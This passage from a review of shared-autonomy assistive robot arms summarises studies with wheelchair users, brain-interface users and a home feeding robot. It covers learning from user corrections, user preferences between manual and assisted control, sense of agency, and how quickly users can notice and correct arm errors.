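In the first study, ten people without disabilities performed two tasks that were new to the robot, reaching for a cup and opening a drawer. They did each task nine times, and the software retrained after every three attempts. Once it had trained on six attempts, people steered for a significantly smaller share of the drawer task than they did without assistance. Learning the new tasks did not significantly reduce the help it gave with older ones. A standard system that had only a notepad and a roll of tape as possible targets pulled the arm towards the notepad when someone tried to open the drawer, resulting in a deadlock with the user.

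Ten other people tested how well SARI and Zurek and colleagues' confidence method returned control to the user. They dropped a lemon into a pan, poured soup and stirred, both with robots that had already learned the task and with robots that had not. The confidence method had returned control successfully in its own study, but here it kept assisting at close to the maximum weight even in tasks the robot had not learned, and people took significantly longer than with no assistance. SARI's confidence was much lower in those tasks, and nine of the ten people preferred SARI. The result may not carry over to simple reaching, because Jonnavittula and colleagues built their own version of the confidence method and the tasks were continuous motions such as stirring.

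The blending weight in this study was capped at 0.6 so that the user could always steer the robot. But this cap is above the limit of 0.5 calculated earlier for head-on conflicts, so the user still depends on the robot's confidence falling when she does something new.

The robot's confidence may not fall if the new task is close to an old one, which is the worst case in Jonnavittula and colleagues' mathematical analysis. Suppose the user has always kept her cup in one place and now keeps it 10 cm to the left. If the robot is certain that she wants the old place, its commands have a weight of 0.6, and both user and robot slow down as they approach their targets, the arm can settle 6 cm from the cup. The measured errors were smaller than this bound. Jonnavittula and colleagues also found that noisier past inputs increase the possible error because they make a new goal harder to distinguish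 from an old one, which is a concern for users with tremor.

In simulation, SARI's accuracy stayed about the same as it learned up to 20 goals, but its performance worsened as the number of kitchen skills it learned grew to eight. Different skills can move the arm through the same positions, which makes it harder to tell which one the user has begun. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest using separate models for contexts such as cooking and eating.

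The only disabled participant, who operates robot arms every day, controlled the arm remotely for an hour through buttons on a web page. Both learning methods reduced the share of time the participant spent giving input, and SARI opposed those inputs less. The pilot covered only tasks that the robot already knew, so it did not test whether SARI would return control to this user.

### Updating after every attempt

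SARI needs several repetitions before its help improves. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes ILSA, which updates after every attempt. ILSA also addresses a different problem, where the robot knows the task but something in the room makes its usual method fail.

ILSA starts with 50 simple simulated movements per task. During use, a neural network combines the user's joystick input with the positions of the arm and objects to choose a movement. If that movement is within 60° of the user's push, the arm carries it out. If the two differ by more, the arm pauses briefly, which gives the user a chance to notice a slip. If she keeps pushing the same way, the arm follows her command instead.

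This rule reacts to large disagreements. If a fork is 20 cm from the user's mouth and heading 3 cm to one side, a push straight at her mouth differs from the fork's direction by less than 9°, which is too little to trigger an override, though a push directly sideways would trigger one.

After each attempt, ILSA edits the recorded movement before learning from it. In one task, the arm had to take a cup of cereal from under a shelf, but the initial training did not include the shelf. The arm went up and hit it, and the user had to push down to free the cup. Copying the whole attempt would teach the robot to go up and then down. ILSA instead replaces the robot's mistaken movement and the user's correction with a straight line from where the mistake began to where the correction ended. This works for the shelf, but if the user had steered the arm around a vase, the straight line could go through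 the vase.

Updating the network on one attempt could also overwrite what it learned earlier. To prevent this, ILSA updates only one part of the network and continues to train an intermediate output on the simulated movements. In one researcher's tests, versions without these safeguards improved more slowly or performed worse on unfamiliar arrangements of the objects.

Twenty people with no experience of controlling robots took part in the main study, in two groups of ten. One group compared ILSA with direct joystick control, and the other compared joystick control with a version of ILSA that did not learn. Everyone did each task four times per method, with the objects in different places. With ILSA, the average time to pour cereal fell from 92.1 seconds on the first attempt to 47.9 on the fourth, and the average time to put a pill bottle in a drawer fell from 82.0 to 52.7. By the fourth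 attempt, ILSA was significantly faster than the version that did not learn, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Over all four attempts, ILSA took 51% less time than joystick control on the pill bottle task, but only 13% less on the cereal task. Participants felt significantly more in control with ILSA on the pill bottle task but not on the cereal task. They used a two-joystick controller, which many users of assistive arms could not operate.

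### When yesterday's correction becomes today's default

A lasting correction can become wrong even if the robot interpreted it correctly. Losey and colleagues note that what people want can change from day to day. A user with a sore jaw might push the fork back on Monday to make it stop further from her lips. If the robot keeps that preference, the fork will also stop short on Tuesday, even if her jaw has recovered, and she will have to undo her own correction. The designer has to decide whether each meal starts with the original costs or those from the day before.

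Small mistakes can also build up. If the robot keeps its costs overnight and the slip towards the laptop happens on five days, the unwanted cost grows from 0.2 to 1.0. The user would then need five clean pushes of the same size in the other direction to remove it. She might not know that, because she sees where the arm goes but not the costs behind it. Bobu and colleagues say researchers need to do more work on how a robot can convey what it has learned.

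This is fairly easy to design when the robot uses a short list of named features. A screen could show that the robot now prefers to carry cups low and close to the laptop, and let the user delete the second preference. The networks in SARI and ILSA have no such list. But SARI keeps a record of past attempts, so a designer could let the user delete Monday's attempt and retrain the system. Retraining took less than ten minutes per model in the second study. Neither system, as described, gives the user a control for this.

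How quickly a robot learns also affects how easily the user can change her mind. Because ILSA updates after every attempt, one unusual day can change how the robot behaves the next. SARI learns from the whole record, so one odd attempt among 30 should matter less, but a user who permanently changes how she wants something done may have to outweigh 30 examples of the old way. Jonnavittula and colleagues also acknowledge that people may stop giving input once they expect the robot to recognise the task. The record would then contain less evidence of what they want now.

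The two 2026 systems from the last section that learn from language make some of this easier. A person who types that coffee should stay away from electronics names the feature she cares about, so the robot doesn't have to infer it from an imprecise push. Her sentence could also label what the robot learned, so that she could later read the lesson and withdraw it. She would still need to say whether she meant it for this cup of coffee or for every cup from now on.

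## What have trials found about performance and the feeling of control?

Most of the experiments described so far used able-bodied volunteers, many of them students. Such experiments can test whether an algorithm infers the right goal or learns the right thing from a push, but they are weaker evidence of whether someone who needs the arm would get more done with it or want to use it. Several teams have therefore tested shared autonomy with people who have motor impairments. Assistance usually made their tasks faster and less demanding, but many participants still preferred to steer for themselves.

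### A trial with twelve power wheelchair users

*Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the system that Ding and colleagues had built for the drink task. The user steers the arm to a printed tag, and the arm then does the precise part itself. The twelve participants were aged 20 to 77 and had conditions including cerebral palsy, muscular dystrophy and spinal cord injury. None had used a robot arm before.

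Participants did the drink task on one visit and made popcorn on the other. The popcorn task had ten steps, from pressing a lever that released the kernels to closing the microwave. For each task, participants did two trials with the shared system and then two with the joystick alone. They had up to five minutes for each step. The table gives results for seven of the 16 steps. Its average times include failed attempts.

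| Step | Success with joystick | Success with shared control | Time with joystick | Time with shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | 39% | 100% | 195 s | 16 s |
| Grasp the drink cup | 96% | 96% | 115 s | 60 s |
| Fill the cup | 100% | 96% | 65 s | 88 s |
| Pour kernels into the jug | 78% | 100% | 170 s | 30 s |
| Grasp the jug's lid | 65% | 88% | 171 s | 111 s |
| Place the lid on the jug | 57% | 67% | 180 s | 119 s |
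| Open the microwave | 100% | 83% | 119 s | 133 s |

The cabinet door made the most difference. Several participants avoided the mode that turns the wrist and instead pulled in straight lines. The door swings on an arc, so it often bounced back.

The average step times for the drink task add up to 9.9 minutes with the joystick and 5.7 minutes with shared control, a saving of 43%. The door accounts for 70% of that saving. If the trial had used an open shelf instead, shared control would have saved only 19%. The popcorn task took about 19 minutes with the joystick and 12 with shared control.

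The shared system did worse than the joystick at opening the microwave. In two of its four failures, participants grew impatient and interrupted the arm while it was lining up with the button. The arm then pushed off-centre, and they had to finish opening the door themselves. In another failure, bright sunlight made it hard for the camera to detect the printed tag.

Participants rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100. The median fell from 40.4 with the joystick to 22.5 with shared control for the drink task, and from 50.4 to 24.6 for the popcorn task. Usability ratings did not differ significantly between the two control methods. Six people preferred shared control, five preferred the joystick, and one liked both.

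People who preferred the joystick said it gave them more control and flexibility, and that they could get better at it with practice. Several wanted to beat the automatic system's time. Those who preferred shared control liked not having to think through each step, especially when they were tired. One participant expected to enjoy manual control until the novelty wore off, and then to want the faster method for tasks such as getting a guest a drink.

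Everyone used the shared system first and the joystick second, so practice should have helped with the joystick and can't explain why shared control was faster. Fatigue might explain some of the difference, because participants were more tired by the time they used the joystick. The researchers originally planned one six-hour session, but changed to two shorter visits after the first five people became exhausted, and left those five out of the results. The order could also have affected preferences, since people had practised the task most by the time they reached the joystick.

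### Preferring the slower method

An earlier study by the same group found a stronger preference for the joystick. In 2023, Styler and colleagues recruited ten power wheelchair users at the National Veterans Wheelchair Games, a sports event in Portland, Oregon. Each made popcorn once with the automatic functions and once with the joystick, in a shorter version of the task that ended when they put the lid on the jug. The task took an average of 5.5 minutes and 17 mode switches with the automatic functions, and 15.7 minutes and 165 switches with the joystick. Participants found the joystick significantly more mentally demanding, and one was too exhausted to finish.

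In a third round, participants could steer with the joystick and ask the robot to take over at any point. A researcher stood in for the software and drove the arm with a game controller. Seven people asked for help, at different points in the task. Three asked because they could not see well enough, either because the arm blocked their view or because they found it hard to judge distances. Others asked because they were tired, had given up after several attempts, or wanted to avoid spilling the kernels. Four of the seven also asked for information, such as whether the lid was centred over the jug.

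When the ten participants had to choose, seven preferred the joystick and three preferred asking for help when they wanted it. Nobody chose the fixed automatic functions, although all ten had a good impression of the arm moving by itself. Some saw automation as a backup for when they were ill or got stuck. One participant, told that they could say "robot takeover", replied, "I'm not a coward." Styler and colleagues suggest that words like "help" and "takeover" could themselves discourage people from using assistance.

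These participants had much better use of their arms than most people who own a robot arm. On a 128-point questionnaire about arm and hand function, their median score was 83, compared with 5 for current owners. Eight could already drink from a cup without help. They could treat the task as a challenge, whereas someone who can't lift a cup has more to gain from a robot that reliably brings one. One participant said that a friend with a higher-level spinal injury might benefit more from the automatic functions. Styler and colleagues also cite interviews in which current owners said they wanted automation for repetitive or precise tasks.

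Users may not prefer the more automatic system. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim and colleagues (2012) studied people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive arm. The group with manual control was significantly more satisfied than the group with the autonomous mode. Because the study compared two groups, it is weaker evidence of what each person would choose after trying both modes.

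### One method with three input devices

Not everyone can use a joystick. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could use the same form of shared control through different devices. The software chooses which movements the user can control, as in Goldau and Frese's earlier work, and shows them as arrows on smart glasses.

The team recruited 24 wheelchair users at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care in Düsseldorf. Twenty had limited use of their arms and hands, and three had none. Sixteen controlled the arm with head movements and eight with a joystick, depending on which they could use. Sixteen participants also tried large buttons they could press with any part of the body. The task was to take a box from a shelf and put it in a basket. Everyone managed it after one guided practice run, and the team measured 81 trials.

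Completion times and numbers of mode switches did not differ significantly between devices. Goldau and colleagues conclude from this that the method works with different devices. The success rate supports that conclusion, but groups this small could miss a substantial difference, so the study doesn't show that the devices perform equally well. The researchers also call the method a significant improvement on current best practice, but the study could not test this because nobody did the task with ordinary manual control.

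Most participants said the method was hard at first and easier after a short time. People who already drove a robot arm with a joystick struggled to transfer their skill, because the suggested movements did not follow the fixed directions they were used to. Many couldn't tell what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, particularly when the movement was a rotation or a curve. Some wanted to be able to switch to plain manual control, which the system did not offer. Most of those who tried the buttons preferred them to their first device.

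The researchers also asked participants how much automation they wanted, from 0 (full manual control) to 10 (full automation). The most common answer was 5, the other answers were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants said they wanted to stay independent of technical devices, but agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential. They had just spent up to an hour with a system near the middle of the scale, which might have influenced their answers.

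### Eating outside the laboratory

Laboratory tasks leave out much of what can go wrong in daily life. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of a feeding arm from the University of Washington. The user opens a web page on a phone or tablet and taps a piece of food in the camera image. The arm skewers it and brings it to the user's mouth.

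Two men with quadriplegia helped design and evaluate the system as community researchers. One of them helped the team list what could go wrong during a meal. The user might cough, get drawn into a conversation or press the wrong button. The arm might miss the food or stop too far from the user's face, or the network might fail. He observed that users could deal with many of these problems if they had enough control.

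The team therefore gave the system variable autonomy, which lets the user change how much the robot does by itself. The user can pause the arm while it is moving, and the app then offers choices such as trying again or going back a step. If none of those works, the user can steer the gripper or turn individual joints.

In the first study, five people with motor impairments and the second community researcher each ate a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. The arm picked up food successfully on 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person. It then stopped where the user could eat the bite every time for all but one person, for whom it did so 94% of the time. A typical bite took between one minute and almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

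Participants rated the robot higher than a caregiver for independence and for control over when and what they ate. Their usability ratings ranged from an F to an A+. The man who gave the F sometimes fed himself with a technique that already did much of what the robot could do.

Across the six meals, users resolved 47 unexpected events themselves, and the researchers intervened 24 times. One man resolved 22 of the 47, partly because full-screen pop-ups kept interrupting the app. The others varied widely, with one participant resolving eight of nine events and another only two of 12. (The paper's text appears to swap these two participants' rates.) Fifteen of the researchers' interventions were physical, such as moving the plate or realigning the fork in the gripper, so without the researchers, users would still have needed someone nearby.

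The researchers had not introduced the five participants to direct steering, so the first study tested only simpler kinds of recovery, such as repeating a movement. The evidence for steering comes from the second study, in which the second community researcher used the arm at home for five days and ate ten meals. He has a high spinal cord injury and operated the app with a joystick he moved with his mouth.

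Poor lighting sometimes made the robot's face detection so unreliable that the user did not want the fork to approach him on its own. He steered it to his mouth instead, which took many separate movements and could be mentally tiring. He then changed the position where the arm rests before a bite, so that turning a single joint would bring the fork straight to his mouth. After that, each approach took one button press.

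Picking up the food caused other problems. Damage in transit had shifted the camera slightly, and even an error of 5 mm could make food roll away from the fork. He sometimes let the arm move above the food, paused it, and steered the rest of the way. At other times, the software rejected every path to the food because each would have turned a joint too far. Steering the arm to a new starting position let the software try again.

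In six of the ten meals, the arm brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth by itself, and in five it also picked up at least 80% by itself. In the other meals, he combined automation with steering. He said eating with the arm took three times as long as having someone feed him, but called it "weirdly empowering". An occupational therapist rated his independence at meals as having improved from "dependent" to "supervision", which means a caregiver stays on standby. He could eat while watching television, while having dinner with a caregiver, and while a caregiver did the laundry, but not while working, because he had to pay attention to the robot and could not dictate while chewing.

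This shows that a user can recover from failures that the designers did not foresee, but it doesn't show how many users could do the same. This user had helped design the system and co-wrote the paper. Researchers set up the arm for each meal, cut the food and monitored the software. He did not expect to use the arm for every meal, and thought it reasonable that caregivers might prefer to feed him if setup took too long.

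### When unassisted control barely works

In the studies so far, manual control was slow, but most people could use it. With a brain-controlled arm, however, the user's input may be too unreliable to complete the task. Downey, Weiss and colleagues tested the arm that Muelling and colleagues had built for people with electrodes implanted in the brain (*Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, 2016).

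Two people with tetraplegia used the arm to pick up cubes and put them on a box. The researchers randomised the order of assisted and unassisted trials and did not tell participants which they were doing. The first participant succeeded in 78% of trials with assistance and 22% without. The second succeeded in 46% with assistance and never without. Both rated the task's difficulty at about 4 out of 10 with assistance and about 8 without. The second participant's electrodes were in areas outside the motor cortex, which probably made his control worse.

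The researchers also tested whether the participant could choose between objects, because the assistance could have helped him by moving the arm to whichever object was closest. They put two cubes 10 cm apart and told him, but not the software, which one to lift. He lifted the right one in 92% of assisted trials and 46% of unassisted trials. The median successful attempt took 8.3 seconds with assistance and 26.3 seconds without.

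The software assisted with reaching only when the hand was inside a cone extending 25 cm from the object. According to the paper's formula, the user's share of the movement falls to half about 15 cm from the grasp and to 0.1% at the grasp. The user could regain full control by steering out of the cone, and one participant once moved away from an object the software had wrongly chosen. Neither participant said that the assistance interfered with what they wanted to do. However, Downey and colleagues measured difficulty and did not ask participants to rate their sense of control.

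*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025) describes a UCLA system that does not require surgery. It reads the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and combines this signal with assistance from AI software. With the assistance, one participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the unassisted rate. The participant could also use a robot arm to move blocks to different locations, which was impossible without assistance.

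These results suggest that what a preference for manual control means might depend on whether the user can complete the task alone. A wheelchair user who chooses the joystick accepts a slower task in exchange for more control, but someone who can't complete the task without help would have to give it up.

### Does assistance reduce the sense of agency?

Sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. It differs from preference, because a tired user may choose an automatic system to save effort even if she feels less responsible for what the arm does.

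*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) found that people performed better at the task but felt less agency as the robot's share of control increased. This suggests a trade-off, and designers who measure only speed and success would miss the loss of agency.

A January 2026 study, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues), seems at first to contradict this. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen. Each controlled a mobile robot with eye movements and imagined hand movements, which a cap of electrodes detected, and could cancel a wrongly detected choice by clenching their jaw. Both people had to be served the food and drink the researchers had assigned them.

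The study compared three levels of autonomy:

- **Assisted teleoperation:** participants drove the robot around the kitchen with their eyes, looked at an object to select it, and chose an action by imagining a movement.
- **Shared autonomy:** participants looked at a place, such as the cupboard, and the robot drove there by itself. They still chose the objects and actions.
- **Full automation:** participants chose only the food and drink, and the robot did the rest.

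Participants generally preferred full automation. They rated it significantly lower for workload and higher for ease of use than the other two levels. According to the paper's introduction, the most manual level was also significantly worse for sense of agency, which would be the opposite of what Collier and colleagues found.

The paper's own results do not support that statement. Douglas and colleagues measured feeling in control and feeling helpless on separate scales. The level of autonomy had a barely significant overall effect on feeling in control (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The average rating for feeling in control was highest for shared autonomy and lowest for full automation, with the most manual level in between. The difference between shared autonomy and full automation came closest to significance (p = 0.065).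 Feelings of helplessness did not differ significantly between levels.

The two studies therefore conflict much less than the introduction suggests. In both, the most automated condition tended to give people the least sense of agency. Two results from the 2026 study still need explaining. Manual control did not give people the greatest sense of agency, and they preferred the level at which they felt least in control.

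Unreliable input could explain part of this. If the software correctly detected an imagined movement 80% of the time, it would get every choice right 64% of the time in a task that needs two choices, but only 41% of the time in a task that needs four. More manual control therefore gives the robot more occasions to do something the user did not choose. Taking over some of the movement removes real control from a user with a reliable joystick, but when the signal is noisy, the same assistance might make the result match her intentions more often.

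Under full automation, the robot can deliver the wrong meal if the system misreads the user's choice. At the other levels, the user has more chances to notice and correct an error. This may be why Douglas and colleagues found shared autonomy more reliable when the brain signals were noisy.

The levels also differed in how the robot responded to a failed grasp. Under assisted teleoperation, the participant had to select the object and action again. Under shared autonomy, the robot retried once before asking the participant to repeat the commands. Under full automation, it kept trying by itself. Some of the extra work under assisted teleoperation therefore came from the robot's mistakes, and giving every level the same number of automatic retries might have reduced the differences in workload.

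It also matters which part of the task the robot takes over. In the kitchen study, the robot drove itself between the cupboard and the table, but participants still decided what to pick up and what to do with it. Someone who thinks of her action as "getting the pasta" might lose little agency when the robot drives itself. Assistance that changes the direction of her hand movement, however, interferes with something she is doing at that moment. This difference could explain why shared autonomy did not reduce agency in the kitchen, although neither study tested that explanation directly.

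The participants in the kitchen had little reason to want control. The researchers chose their meals, the food was simulated, and nobody needed the robot to live independently. By contrast, many of the wheelchair users in Styler and colleagues' studies spoke about mastering a skill or doing something for themselves. A better test would give people with motor impairments both a reliable and an unreliable input at each level of autonomy, and let them choose their own food.

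### How much the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for performance. Assistance made difficult wrist movements easier for wheelchair users, and it helped people with brain implants do tasks that they often could not do without it. These improvements were large and appeared with different arms and inputs. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on the task, as the cabinet door shows. Most of the trials also used prepared objects, so a system that saves four minutes in a kitchen with printed tags may save no time without the tags.

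The evidence about preferences is much weaker because the samples are small. In the 2025 wheelchair trial, six of 12 people preferred shared control (95% confidence interval 21% to 79%). Among the veterans, seven of 10 preferred the joystick (35% to 93%). Both intervals include 50%, so the studies can't establish that most users prefer either method. They do show that both preferences are common enough that a designer should not assume either one.

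Small samples are normal in this field. Of the 195 papers in Hagenow and colleagues' survey, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median of ten mentioned earlier excludes them. These papers can show that a method works in a particular demonstration, but not how people differ in using it.

Short trials also make it hard to tell what users would prefer after long use. Participants in the wheelchair studies were learning a new arm, so the joystick was near its most difficult and most novel. Some said that manual control became more comfortable with practice, which could strengthen the preference for it. But people may care less about mastering a task once they have done it a hundred times. The home feeding study lasted five days, which gave a user enough time to invent a shortcut but was too short to show what he would still choose to do a year later.

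Results from healthy volunteers carry over better for some questions than for others. An algorithm that cannot represent a spoon missing from its list will fail the same way whoever pushes the joystick, so experiments with these volunteers can find many software faults. They can also compare two algorithms under the same inputs, as long as the ranking doesn't depend on how noisy or weak those inputs are. That condition is often doubtful, as the earlier example of the half-strength push shows.

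Times and workload measured in healthy volunteers carry over less well to the intended users. Healthy volunteers can usually make precise inputs for longer without tiring, so they may need assistance less, and their results could underestimate its benefit. Their results could also overestimate the benefit if the software relies on signals that a disabled user can't produce consistently.

Preferences and sense of agency are the hardest to predict from healthy volunteers, because they depend on what the arm would replace in a person's life. A student can pick up the cup by hand, while the man who used the feeding arm at home would otherwise have been fed by a caregiver. Even a study of wheelchair users may not predict how future owners will feel if its participants can already drink by themselves, as most of the veterans in Portland could.

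## Why do some corrections come too late, or fail to say what the user means?

Before a correction can change the arm's motion, the user has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and produce an input, and the device has to register the input she intended. Any of these steps can fail. The arm may block her view, she may forget which input does what, or a sip-and-puff device may register a hard puff when she meant a soft one. Most trials report task times and success rates, which don't show which step failed.

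### How far the arm moves before it responds

Until the arm responds to a correction, it carries on with what it was doing. The distance it covers is

distance = speed × total delay.

Suppose the user takes 0.5 seconds to notice an error, 0.3 to decide and 0.3 to push the stick, and the device and software take another 0.1. The total delay is 1.2 seconds. An arm moving at 0.15 m/s covers 18 cm in that time, and one moving at 0.05 m/s covers 6 cm. Braking at 0.5 m/s² adds 2.25 cm at the higher speed and 0.25 cm at the lower, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

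If the user starts to cough when a fork is 10 cm from her lips, the slower fork begins to respond when it is still 4 cm away. The faster fork reaches her lips after 0.67 seconds, before she has decided what to do.

An aiming error leaves even less time, because at first she can't see it. Suppose the fork starts 20 cm away and heads for a point 3 cm to the right of her mouth. It is 1 cm off the correct line after about 6.7 cm of travel, and 2 cm off after 13.3 cm. If she notices the error at 1 cm, the slower fork still has about 7 cm to go when her correction takes effect. If she doesn't notice until 2 cm, it has less than 1 cm to go. In either case, the faster fork arrives before she can correct it.

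Switching modes can use up the time left for a correction. In a study by Herlant and colleagues, able-bodied novices took roughly one to three seconds per switch, during which an arm moving at 0.05 m/s travels another 5 to 15 cm. If the stick is controlling the wrist when the fork drifts sideways, the user has to switch modes first and may not be able to correct the drift before the fork arrives.

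### What researchers have measured

Few studies of assistive arms time the whole sequence from an error to the arm's response. *The Interface Usage Skills Test* (Nejati Javaremi, Sinaga and colleagues, 2022) describes a free app that could measure part of it for each user. An arrow appears on a screen, and the user tries to give the same command with her own wheelchair controls. The app records how long her command takes to first come within 5° of the arrow (the response delay) and how long it takes to settle within that range (the settling time). For someone with a tremor, the settling time could be much longer. The paper doesn't report delays for actual users. The arrow also shows the user when to act and in which direction, so the test leaves out most of the time she would need to notice an error and choose a response.

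The closest measurements of how long people take to correct a robot come from robots other than assistive arms. In *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025), 33 people watched a two-armed robot move objects to plates and were asked to say "stop" if it made a mistake. When it went for the wrong object, they said "stop" an average of 5.5 seconds after it began the action, and the fastest took 2.4 seconds. These times overstate how slowly people react because they include the period before the mistake was visible, but they also include the time people needed to work out what the robot was doing, which a simple reaction test would miss. After hearing "stop", the robot put down whatever it was holding before it halted, which a feeding arm should not do with a fork beside someone's face.

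### Reacting without giving a command

People often show that they have seen an error before they do anything about it. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five people's faces reacted on average 0.02 seconds before the coded start of an error, because some of them anticipated the error. The software that analyzed their faces took about six seconds to detect an error. An arm that relied on this software and moved at 0.05 m/s would travel 30 cm in that time.

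*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robot errors outside the laboratory, found that people reacted to 98% of errors but took an average of 18.8 seconds to do so. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably account for much of that average. In 69% of interactions, people responded to repeated errors by physically helping the robot, which many users of assistive arms cannot do.

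A reaction also has to indicate what is wrong. People volunteered some information about the problem for 58% of the errors. For the other errors, the robot had little information about what to correct, since "Oh no" could mean that the fork is too close, too fast or carrying the wrong food.

The brain produces a characteristic electrical signal when a person recognises an error, and researchers have tried to detect this signal through the scalp. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, had 15 people steer a robot arm with their right hand. In 30% of trials the arm unexpectedly stopped obeying them, and they regained control if the software detected the error signal. The software detected 70% of the errors and gave no false alarm in 86.8% of cases without an error.

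Those rates would cause trouble in a home, where errors should be rarer. Suppose the same rates applied to each movement and 5% of movements went wrong. Out of 1,000 movements, the software would catch 35 of the 50 errors and raise about 125 false alarms, so nearly four in five alarms would be false. The signal may also be harder to use in the people who need it. In *Feel Your Reach*, eight people with spinal cord injuries had weaker error signals on average than eight people without, and their signals varied more in shape from person to person. Those with a clear signal still got results above chance.

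### Inputs the user did not mean

If the user gives a command herself, her body or the device can change it before it reaches the arm. *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, by Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, lists causes including spasticity, tremor, fatigue, stress and complicated mappings between the device and the arm.

These causes call for different remedies. A tremor swings back and forth, so software can average much of it away, but averaging delays the response to a real correction. A spasm may produce one strong, steady push that looks just like a deliberate command. Fatigue can weaken the user's pushes during a meal until she can no longer outweigh the robot's commands under the same blending rule. Brain interfaces add decoding errors, and Keyl, Schneiders and colleagues (2019), in *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials Between Individuals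 With Spinal Cord Injury*, call the interfaces' high rate of false classifications a major drawback.

The user may also choose the wrong input. With a sip-and-puff straw, a soft puff might move the arm forward while a hard puff changes the mode. If she confuses the two under time pressure, she will send the wrong command even though she puffs exactly as she intended.

### Correcting the correction

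Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, built software that tries to recover the command the user meant. It separates three things: the action she wants from the robot, the input she intends to make, and the input the device measures. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | measured) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(measured | intended) × P(intended | action),

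where the sum runs over the inputs she might have intended. The last term covers mistakes about which input does what, and the one before it covers physical slips. The software learns both from tests with each user. In one test, she picks the input for a pictured action. In the other, she produces a named input such as "soft puff".

Suppose a user always tries to puff softly to move forward and hard to change mode, but 30% of her soft puffs register as hard. Her hard puffs register correctly 90% of the time. The device measures a hard puff when the software estimates a 95% chance that she wants to move forward and a 5% chance that she wants to change mode. An intended soft puff has a weight of 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, and an intended hard puff has a weight of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the software calculates an 86% probability that she meant to puff softly. If that probability is high enough, the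 software either blocks the input or replaces it with a soft puff. Otherwise it lets the hard puff through.

Ten people tried both versions with a sip-and-puff straw, moving a simulated robot along set paths. They had 50 seconds for each of 360 trials, a third of them without help. When the software replaced unintended inputs, people finished significantly faster and succeeded more often than without help, and they reported a lower workload. When it blocked those inputs instead, they were slower than without help. The robot's three modes formed a cycle, so a person could have reached the right mode by switching twice in the wrong direction, but the software kept blocking the first switch. Participants still rated blocking as easier to use than no assistance.

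Because the paths were set, the software knew the best action at every step, an advantage it would lack in a kitchen. Suppose the user makes the hard puff on purpose, because the food is sliding off the fork and she wants to switch to controlling the wrist. The software makes the same calculation, again finds an 86% chance of a slip, and may move the fork forward. Repeating the puff doesn't help, because the method judges each input separately. If the software combined the evidence, each hard puff would divide the odds of a slip by three, and a mode switch would become the likelier explanation on the third. But this assumes that slips are independent, and a user who puffs too hard because she is tense could make the same slip three times in a row.

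Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall tested a later version on a real seven-joint arm, without giving the software the user's plan. The software interferes only when a command would make the gripper hit a known object. It then treats the command as unintended and either substitutes a likelier one or blocks the motion.

Two people with spinal cord injuries used it to move a cup from a shelf to a table, and each made two attempts per condition. One was a 40-year-old woman who drove a powered wheelchair every day, and the other was a 58-year-old man who did not use one.

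| | Woman, no help | Woman, with help | Man, no help | Man, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Collisions, both attempts | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Average mode switches | 41.5 | 47 | 130.5 | 188.5 |
| Average time | 143 s | 136.5 s | 491.5 s | 350.5 s |

The help prevented every collision and saved the man over two minutes per attempt, but he succeeded no more often. Mode switches increased for both participants, and Nejati Javaremi and colleagues can't tell whether the software made useful switches for the users or guessed wrongly and left them to recover. Both participants found the robot obstructive and were confused partly because they didn't fully understand what the help was doing.

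The assumption that users never intend a collision also fails in ordinary tasks. In Ding and colleagues' drink task, the user fills the cup by pressing it against the tap. Software that makes this assumption could treat the press as a mistake unless a designer lists the tap as an exception.

### Errors the user does not notice

Even with a perfect input device, a user can't correct a problem she doesn't notice, and sometimes she can't see it. The device can itself block her view, since a straw or head tracker often sits in front of the face. *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson, 2025) describes a head-worn motion sensor that avoids this. Henry Evans, a non-speaking man with quadriplegia, used it at home for seven days to drive a mobile robot. Steering this way was still demanding, but when the software lined up the gripper for him, he fetched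 a can in 70% less time and depended less on a clear view of it.

Even with a clear view of the arm, the user can't see which goal the robot has inferred. If a cup and a bottle stand close together, the arm moves in almost the same direction to reach either one, so the robot may have selected the wrong object several seconds before its path shows the error.

Farhadi and colleagues warn of automation complacency, in which people trust a mostly reliable system so much that they miss its rare failures. They also warn that users can lose skill, which would slow a correction even after the user notices the error. Both risks may grow as the arm improves, because the user has fewer errors to correct. At 20 bites a meal, a user would correct an arm that misaims one bite in 20 about once a meal, but only about once in 50 meals if it misaims one bite in 1,000.

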